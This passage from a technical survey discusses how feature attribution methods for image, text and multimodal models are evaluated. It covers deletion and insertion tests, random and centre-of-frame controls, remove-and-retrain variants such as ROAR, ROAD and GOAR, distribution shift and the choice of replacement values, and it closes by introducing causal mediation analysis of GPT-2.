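These numbers can only be judged by comparison, most naturally with a random ranking. For the example model, the average over all 24 possible orders is 0.583 for both deletion and insertion. The two always match on average if they share a reference and a symmetric set of steps, because a random set of features left in place after deletion is no different from a random set put in place by insertion. Insertion minus deletion is therefore a convenient single score, with zero as its chance level. The tester should average over many random rankings, because one order in twelve reaches the best deletion score of 0.46 by luck.

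A method that beats random rankings may still reveal very little about the model. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, tested attributions for VideoMamba, a video classifier, against a second control that ranks regions by how close they are to the centre of the frame, without using the model or the predicted class. For regions within frames of the Something-Something dataset, which shows people handling objects, the insertion-minus-deletion gap was −0.031 for random rankings, 0.101 for the centre ranking and 0.205 for integrated gradients. Assuming that the action was in the middle of the frame was therefore enough to get about half the gap that integrated gradients achieved. On COIN, a dataset of instructional videos, the centre ranking reached only 0.009 and integrated gradients 0.250, which is much stronger evidence for the integrated gradients map.

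### How standard methods score on images

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ran eleven standard attribution methods through the same deletion and insertion tests. They replaced pixels with zeros and used 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each of two convolutional networks. The table gives six of the methods. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the output it produces. Extremal Perturbation searches for the region of a fixed size that most affects the output.

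| Method | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.039 |
| Plain gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.395 | 0.117 | 0.339 | 0.075 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.431 | 0.103 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.473 | 0.130 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.453 | 0.102 |

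Integrated gradients had the best deletion score of the eleven methods and the worst insertion score. The same happened for both networks on a dataset of bird photographs. Using only one of these scores would therefore make integrated gradients look like either the most or the least faithful method, depending on the score chosen.

The methods in the top three rows differ from the others in that they score single pixels. The use of gradients does not explain the split, since Grad-CAM uses them too. The single-pixel methods often give neighbouring pixels very different scores, so the top tenth of the map tends to be dots scattered across the picture. Deleting the dots leaves holes everywhere, and inserting them leaves them isolated on a blank background. The classifier may lose confidence in both cases simply because it never saw such images in training. A low output improves the deletion score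 and worsens the insertion score, whether or not the dots carry evidence. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so deleting or inserting pixels in their order removes or reveals connected areas, which leaves something closer to a photograph.

If this is right, much of the low deletion score of 0.065 may be unrelated to which pixels integrated gradients chose. A random ranking of single pixels would help settle this, but Zhang and McMillan's comparison does not include one. Such a ranking has the same expected score on both tests. If that score were 0.10, for example, integrated gradients would beat it on both, despite having the worst insertion score in the table. Grad-CAM needs a different control, a random ranking of patches the size of its own cells, because removing random patches damages an image less than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

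Redundancy may also contribute. A photograph of a dog contains an ear, a muzzle and fur, and any one of them might be enough for the classifier. A map that concentrates on one part can do well on insertion and poorly on deletion, as the order beginning with $x_1$ did in the example. A map that spreads its top scores over all the parts may do the opposite.

Schinagl and colleagues' results show that the split is not a fixed property of integrated gradients. On ViT-B/16, averaged over the three references, integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM on both insertion (0.554 against 0.498) and deletion (0.186 against 0.286). It also did better on both tests with each reference separately (black, average colour and blur), and on ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches. Schinagl and colleagues describe existing attribution methods for these networks as working on patches. If their version of integrated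 gradients did so, the reversal fits the scattered-pixel explanation. But Grad-CAM was also at a disadvantage, because its design assumes a convolutional network.

Schinagl and colleagues found a cleaner hint in their tests on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They trained a separate network to produce detailed pixel maps, weighting deletion and insertion equally. Its maps scored better than Grad-CAM's on deletion (0.174 versus 0.275, lower is better) but worse on insertion (0.591 versus 0.627, higher is better). So a fine-grained map can show the same split even when it is trained for both scores. The decisive experiment would average the integrated gradients map for ResNet50 over patches the size of Grad-CAM's cells and repeat both tests.

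Scores from different papers do not belong in one ranking. Zhang and McMillan recomputed every map because the scores change with the selected images, the target class, the reference, the preprocessing and the steps. For example, Schinagl and colleagues repeated their ViT-B/16 comparison on 5,000 images that the model classifies with high confidence, using a blurred reference for insertion and black for deletion. The insertion score of integrated gradients rose from 0.554 to 0.741 and that of Grad-CAM from 0.498 to 0.737. The model and methods were the same, but the lead of integrated gradients fell from 0.056 to 0.004.

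### Removing tokens from a prompt

In text, a tester can replace a token with a neutral one or delete it, but deletion shifts the position of every later token. Some tokens should stay in place whatever their score. Input to chat models has fixed markers around each turn, and Yuan and colleagues do not remove these. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ended Llama's input with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model might not answer in the required format and the test would count a badly formatted reply as a changed answer.

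For classification tasks, the test can record the probability of the original answer or whether the answer has changed. Huang and Chan count changed answers, or flips, which they consider more robust. They remove 5% of the tokens at a time and average the flip rate over 20 steps, so a high score is good for deletion and a low one for insertion. Flips are what a user would notice, but counting only flips discards information. If the example model answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0.5, both orders in the table of curves flip the answer at the third deletion and get the same deletion score. Scoring by probability keeps the difference between them, but it also gives a map credit for changes that never affect the answer.

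The table gives Huang and Chan's results for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews (IMDb) and on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Value Zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect.

| Method | Reviews, deletion (high is good) | Reviews, insertion (low is good) | Questions, deletion (high is good) | Questions, insertion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
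| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.128 | 0.285 | 0.114 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0.296 | 0.101 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.229 | 0.209 |

On the reviews, integrated gradients was slightly worse than random on deletion and clearly better on insertion, the reverse of its pattern on ResNet50. Redundancy is a plausible reason. A long review may contain a dozen words of praise, any few of which support the answer "positive", so the answer still has support after the top few are removed. The answer to a factual question more often depends on a single sentence, and on those questions both gradient methods clearly beat random on deletion. But redundancy cannot fully explain the result, because Value Zeroing did much better on the same reviews, which shows that a better deletion order existed.

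Huang and Chan suggest that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on both tests if one records probabilities, because it directly measures the effect of removing each token. The example model is a counterexample, since removing one feature at a time produces the same ties as gradient times input, so Value Zeroing's ranking is worse on average than integrated gradients' on both tests. Removing a single feature measures its effect with all the others present, but most points on the two curves have many features missing.

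### Keeping the same amount of the prompt

Removing whole tokens produces text unlike anything in the training data. Zhixue Zhao and colleagues proposed a softer version, in which a token with score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 keeps its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with probability $s_i$ and otherwise has it set to zero. To measure the effect, they compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token before and after the change. The Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities $p_i$ and $p'_i$ is

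$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\,\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they tend to go, with each token kept with probability $1 - s_i$. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

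$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

Higher values are better for both. Huang and Chan point out that both are flawed because a map's average score determines how much of the prompt is kept. Doubling every score in a map leaves the ranking unchanged but gives the model twice as many tokens. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. The random map ranked second of eight on Soft-NS, with 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

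Their remedy raises all the scores in a map to a power $\alpha$, which the program chooses so that the expected share of retained tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, and neither changes their order. The integrated gradients map of the example, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0), keeps 20% of the features on average. With $\alpha \approx 0.475$ it becomes about (0.52, 0.52, 0.56, 0) and keeps 40%. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 5% to 95%, average 15 random draws at each, and take the area under the resulting curve. The method has a blind spot for maps with exact zeros. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the example map can never keep more than three of its four features.

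With the amount fixed, the random map fell to last place on average on the keeping score for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Integrated gradients beat it by 0.504 to 0.427 on one model and 0.458 to 0.365 on the other. On the removing score, integrated gradients won by 0.864 to 0.779 on one model, but both maps averaged 0.499 on the other. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, integrated gradients scored slightly below random on removal. Much as in the hard deletion results for film reviews, the tokens that gradients pick are useful to keep, but removing them often does no more damage than removing tokens at random. For short film reviews, Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods generally beat random only when the target was above roughly 50%. A map that had found a few decisive words should have beaten random at much lower targets.

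Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average removing score on both models. On one model, the lead comes from a single dataset, BoolQ. Dividing by $H_0$ allows the removing score to exceed 1. Scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ but stayed below 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and Value Zeroing averages 0.57. Results per dataset, or a ranking within each dataset, would be more informative than this average.

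Other recent papers have also used the uncorrected scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares HETA with earlier methods using Soft-NS and Soft-NC. HETA adds second derivatives to catch effects that don't appear in the first derivative, as at the ceiling in the example model. It may well improve on plain gradients, but a higher score on these measures could partly reflect how many tokens each map retains.

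### Scoring generated text and images together

When a model writes a long answer, no single class probability is available. Yuan and colleagues let the model respond once, freeze that response $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the altered input:

$$f(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long and short responses are on the same scale. It works poorly when the answer depends on one detail. If a response has 100 tokens and the probability of the crucial one falls to a tenth, the score drops by only 2.3%. The model also receives the earlier part of the original response at each step. Once the reasoning includes "two dogs", the model can predict the final answer "two" without the picture. Scoring the answer tokens separately would show whether this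 affects the results.

Yuan and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. In the image-only version, they blurred the parts of the picture that correspond to the selected image tokens. In the joint version, they ranked image and text tokens together and also replaced selected words with padding. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks for four of the eight methods. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, and AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network. VTRACE, their own method, adds up contributions along all paths through the generated reasoning.

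| Method | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| HETA | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

VTRACE was best on every benchmark in both versions, whether the model's answers were right or wrong. HETA, which was designed for text, was close to the bottom on images. The comparison has no random ranking, so it is hard to judge how far the weaker methods are above chance. Yuan and colleagues also smooth the curves so that a deletion curve never rises and an insertion curve never falls. This lowers deletion scores and raises insertion scores for every map, so even a random map would have a gap above zero. ReAGent's joint gap of 0.04 may therefore be no better than chance.

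Joint ranking is also difficult because image and text scores may not be on the same scale. In one case the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two of the earlier methods had no image patch among their top ten tokens, which included option letters and punctuation. VTRACE corrects for this by masking the whole image, the whole text and both, then rescaling the image scores to match the measured effects. After the correction, seven of the top ten tokens in the dog example were image patches. Yet adding this step to VTRACE raised average joint insertion only from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowered deletion from 0.200 to 0.187. The joint scores thus change little in response to a correction that can greatly change which tokens rank highest. The correction also uses the likelihood of the frozen response, which the test itself measures, so VTRACE has a small built-in advantage in the joint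 version.

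## Telling lost evidence from unnatural inputs

When the classifier's output falls in a deletion test, the cause may be the loss of evidence it was using or the unnatural appearance of the altered image. The scattered holes left by single-pixel maps suggested that the second can happen. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between altered inputs and training data.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how much unnatural inputs can distort a deletion test. They masked ImageNet photographs in the order given by six attribution methods, and also in random order. Early in the test, random masking lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM did, though its advantage faded as more of the image disappeared. A random order contains no information about the classifier, so this early advantage doesn't make it a better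 explanation than Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang also found that the three methods with isolated top pixels, including the plain gradient, always beat the three whose top pixels form connected areas.

One test separated the effect of the masked pixels' location from the effect of their scattering by masking pixels at random within the top 15,000 to 30,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a Grad-CAM map. This lowered the model's output more than masking in Grad-CAM's order or masking at random across the whole image. The difference from Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the region was masked, and it disappeared once the whole region was masked because the two masks were then identical. Location and scattering therefore both lower the output, and a deletion score combines their effects.

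Masking can also push predictions towards a particular class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier that shifts towards "healthy" when unimportant parts of a scan are hidden, even though the tumour is still visible. Almost any map would then do well on a deletion test of the "tumour" score.

### Retraining on masked images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images. They then measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall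 in accuracy counts in the map's favour.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of computing a map on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and also ran a version that kept the top pixels instead. They trained five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all.

The random ranking shows why retraining matters. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from every ImageNet image reduced the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

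The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive signals) did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every share of pixels removed. Without retraining, the same maps had seemed to work. SmoothGrad did no better, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did far better than random.

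The poor result seems to come partly from how the pixels are sorted. The formulas for the basic maps keep the sign, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks last. Squaring a map ranks pixels only by the size of their scores, and this alone moved the three basic methods above random, though only slightly. The finding that gradients are worse than random therefore applies to signed rankings.

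### Which model does ROAR test?

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, leave ROAR out of their benchmark because a retrained network can find and use other parts of the image. In their view, ROAR measures how informative features are in the data, while attribution methods are meant to show which features a particular model uses. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, likewise object that retraining replaces the model the map was supposed to explain.

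Suppose that $x_4$ always equals $x_3$ in the data for the four-feature model. The model ignores $x_4$, but removing $x_3$ lowers its output by 0.3, so a correct map ranks $x_3$ above $x_4$. If a researcher removes $x_3$ from all the data and retrains, the new model can learn to use $x_4$ and perform just as well. ROAR would then rate $x_3$ as unimportant, although the original model depended on it.

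Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that redundancy can make a good map score poorly, but they argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. With the worst possible ranking, accuracy fell early without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left. This shows that ROAR can expose a ranking that puts useless features first, but not that it can identify which of several useful features a model relies on.

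### When the mask gives away the label

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the mask, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call "class information leakage". Their paper, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, gives the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map puts its highest scores on the object, so the mask covers it. If the object was on the left, the mask leaves a blank patch there, and the retrained network can use the patch to answer "left". Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a good map a poor score.

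They describe it with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount that knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test is meant to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information about the class that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. $I(C;M)$ is the information about the class in the mask alone, and $I(C;M \mid x')$ is what the mask adds once the altered image is known.

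In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. If the patch is black, the remaining pixels add no information about the class beyond what the mask gives. The mask gives one bit and is visible in the image, so the total is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the fill matched the background so well that the patch was undetectable, the total would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and the network would have to guess, as it should.

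To measure how much real masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Leakage may also help explain why gradient maps did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

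### Filling in pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to make the mask hard to find. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}\big) + \tfrac{1}{12}\big(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}\big)$$

The program writes one such equation for every missing pixel and inserts the known pixel values. If two missing pixels touch, each appears in the other's equation, so the program has to solve them together. Suppose pixels $a$ and $b$ are side by side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.50 to $a$ and 0.40 to $b$. Then $a = 0.50 + b/6$ and $b = 0.40 + a/6$, which gives $a \approx 0.58$ and $b \approx 0.50$. Finally, the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their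 exact relation to their neighbours.

The table shows how this changed the rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. The numbers are Spearman correlations between the rankings from two versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
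| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. Skipping the retraining also answers Gevaert and colleagues' objection, since the test again uses the original network.

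The higher consistency is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two tests can agree by sharing a bias. Tests can also disagree for good reasons, as they do for the redundant features in the example model. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

ROAD may itself be biased against maps whose top pixels are scattered. The correlation between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 is 0.89, so filling in an isolated pixel from its neighbours nearly restores it, but filling in a large connected area restores much less. Such a map could therefore do badly in ROAD because the test removes little of the information in its top pixels.

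### Smoother maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, checked whether they could improve a map's score without using the model at all. They either blurred each map or replaced every score with the highest score in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Neither operation looks at the image or the model, so neither can add information about the model. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If $Z$ stands for the model and attribution method, $X$ for the image, $A$ for the map and $\tilde{A}$ for the processed map, then

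$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Blurring still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Taking the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74 and 76, respectively. Only Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing raised another attribution method's ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

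Song and colleagues also construct a case in which the better score is clearly undeserved. The label is the first of two coin flips, and the original map marks whichever flip the model relies on. A processed map that always marks the first flip contains no information about the model, but removing the flip it marks always removes the label, so it gets the best possible ROAR score. Removing the flip marked by the original map leaves the label in place whenever the model relies on the second flip.

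The results on real images are harder to interpret. Processing a map can't add information, but it can make the map's ranking more accurate. Blurring, for example, averages out noise in the gradients, so some of the improvement may reflect a more accurate ranking.

Comparing two random masks gives stronger evidence of bias, since neither has any signal to recover. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after one random rectangle covering half the image was removed. The drop with the rectangle also weakens Hooker and colleagues' argument that a drop in accuracy is evidence for the map, because the rectangle was chosen without using the model.

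Song and colleagues recommend publishing each map's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, next to its ROAR score. Across unprocessed maps, total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. A more direct control would be random noise blurred until it is as smooth as the map under test, because a map that does no better than this noise owes its score to its texture.

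### Shifting the input instead of masking it

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that masking either removes a feature completely or leaves it intact. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one feature and by 2 in another. One map scores the features (1, 2), and another scores them (2, 1). A retrained classifier can separate the classes with either feature, so its accuracy falls only when both are removed, and ROAR rates the two maps equally.

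GOAR removes features gradually and in proportion to their scores:

1. Compute the attribution map for each input.
2. Subtract a multiple of the map from the input.
3. Add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. This pulls the shifted input back towards the real data.
4. Retrain the classifier and count the inputs that it has misclassified at any strength so far.

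The count is cumulative because a large shift can carry an input past the other class, making the two classes separable again. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method scored below random. The retrained networks had learned from grid-like traces of the subtracted maps, another form of leakage.

Park and colleagues compared GOAR with the OpenXAI benchmark, which uses interpretable models to supply known feature weights. On an income dataset, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97 with how much each map overlapped with the most important features, while ROAR's correlated at −0.75. GOAR's scores correlated at only 0.15 with whether the maps had the right signs.

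These correlations may overstate how well GOAR works. GOAR subtracts a map from an input, which treats the map as a direction in which to move the input. This makes sense for a gradient but less so for integrated gradients or SHAP, whose scores are shares of the output. For a model such as logistic regression, the known weights also point in the direction of the gradient. Unsurprisingly, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best in GOAR's tests on real data. GOAR also needs a suitable diffusion model, and it still retrains the classifier, so it too is open to the objection that it tests a different model.

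Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid both masking and retraining by keeping every change tiny. They move each pixel by one brightness level out of 255, using the gradient to choose the direction that should hurt the prediction. They then restore the original pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly.

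They tried the test on 15 combinations of datasets and networks, with two controls that ignore the model. A random map came last and an edge detector second to last in all 15. In the ordinary deletion test, the random map came last in only two cases and the edge detector second to last in three. The rankings of methods were also more consistent across combinations, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion. SmoothGrad came first overall and the plain gradient second.

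This order is close to what the design of the test guarantees. For a step of size $\varepsilon$, restoring pixel $i$ changes the output by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so ranking pixels by the size of their gradient is nearly optimal by construction. In the four-feature model, the gradients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero, and the test would treat both as no more important than $x_4$. The inputs stay close to real photographs, but the test now measures sensitivity to small changes, which is a different property from the effect of removal.

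Nielsen and colleagues' own test has the same bias. They add a scaled-down copy of the map to the image in small steps and record how far accuracy falls. They expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method, and it did best.

### Training the model to accept missing words

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing features lowered the output, because nothing else changed. Their concern is that the output on such inputs may depend on things the model never learned.

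Suppose a developer trains a classifier to predict the sentiment of single words, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a mask token. Every test compares the model's output for the original word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The output for the mask token depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the model's random initial weights, but people who read the explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

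Hase and colleagues therefore train the model on incomplete texts from the start. Each example appears twice in its batch with the same label, once intact and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept. Across six text classification datasets, this training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing tokens.

They also compared five ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its vector to zero, replacing it with a special token, averaging over possible words, and changing the attention mask so the model can't attend to it. Some methods produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the change in training helped much more than the choice of method.

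Unlike ROAR, this approach can test a single explanation, and it tests the same model that makes the predictions. But it only helps people who control the training, because a more tolerant version of an existing model may not work in the same way. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model to cope with missing features, which takes less compute than training one from scratch, but the evaluation then relies on a modified model.

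### Choosing a replacement

For an existing model, the practical choice is usually what to replace the missing features with. Gevaert and colleagues describe the drawbacks of three common options for images. Replacing a pixel with the average colour hardly changes it if it was already close to that colour. Random values destroy the local pattern but add sharp detail that may affect the network's output. Blurring adds less of this detail but may leave the information in place. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion tests, which keeps the images closer to real ones but leaves most of the pixel ranking untested.

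One can check whether a replacement is neutral before testing any map. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes the usual measure, which compares how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with random features removed. If the model predicts one class much more often after removal, the replacement is acting as evidence for that class. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a neutral replacement can still leave too much information behind, as blurring can.

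No replacement passes every check, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on which replacement is used. A ranking can flip even in the four-feature model. With a reference of 0, the order that starts with $x_1$ has a better insertion score than the order that starts with $x_3$, 0.68 to 0.64. With a reference of 0.5, $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 1 before the test begins, so restoring them changes nothing, and the order that starts with $x_3$ has the better score, 0.87 to 0.84.

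To show that a ranking of methods doesn't depend on the choice of replacement, a researcher can repeat the whole test with at least two replacements that have opposite weaknesses, such as the average colour and a blur. The images, target class and step size should stay the same, and each run needs its own random control. Kendall's $\tau$ between the resulting rankings measures overall stability, but it can stay high even when the most important part of the ranking changes. If the top two of eight methods swap places and the rest keep their order, $\tau$ is still 0.93. A claim that one method beats another should therefore rest on the difference between their scores, which should have the same sign with every replacement.

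Repeating a test with new random draws of the same replacement is a weaker check. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this with five draws of the background values for 30 sales series. The gap between the attribution order and a random order stayed between 0.216 and 0.263 for deletion, and between 0.269 and 0.284 for insertion. The result doesn't depend on one lucky draw, but a different kind of background could still change it.

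## Measuring the effect of internal components with causal mediation analysis

Deletion and insertion tests cannot distinguish the two networks from the first section that compute $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ in different ways. Distinguishing them requires intervening on the components between the input and the output. Researchers mostly do this with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

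### Mediation in patients and in language models

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. One can find the direct effect by comparing patients with and without the drug while holding each patient's aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug. The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding the aspirin constant leaves the drug's direct action in place. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug, so that any change in health must come from the aspirin.

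Doctors can rarely make this comparison because it requires knowing how the same patient would behave both with and without the drug. Researchers can, however, run a neural network on the same input repeatedly and make any change to its internal state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this ability to introduce mediation analysis to the study of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their mediators were single neurons and attention heads, which move information between token positions in a transformer.

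Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". They averaged the results over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences with two people and a pronoun, and changed "she" to "he".

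In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching every neuron. Many of the other components reduced the effect, so a small group can match the total while the effects of the rest cancel out.

The single-neuron effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap may come from measuring effects as a ratio. If each of 100 neurons multiplied the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects would add up to 5 and their joint effect would be $1.05^{100} - 1$, or about 130, even if no neuron changed what another did. Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold for several other measures, so the ratio may not explain the whole gap. Adding up the effects on a logarithmic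 scale would test this directly.

### Definitions

Let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ a counterfactual input, which matches it except for the property under study. $M(a)$ is the activation of component $M$ on the clean input, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output when the model runs on $a$ but $M$ has the value it takes on $a'$. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough to calculate four quantities:

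$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(a) - Y(a') \\
\text{natural indirect effect (NIE)} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
\text{pure indirect effect (PIE)} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
\text{interaction (INT)} &= \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}
\end{aligned}
$$

Noising puts the counterfactual activation into the clean run, and the resulting fall in the output is the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising puts the clean activation into the counterfactual run, and the resulting rise is the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction is how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the counterfactual input.

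A variant of Pearl's example shows how large the interaction can be. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, the drug works only with aspirin, and aspirin alone has no effect. Withholding aspirin from the treated patient removes the whole benefit, so the NIE is 1. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient has no effect, so the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 1.

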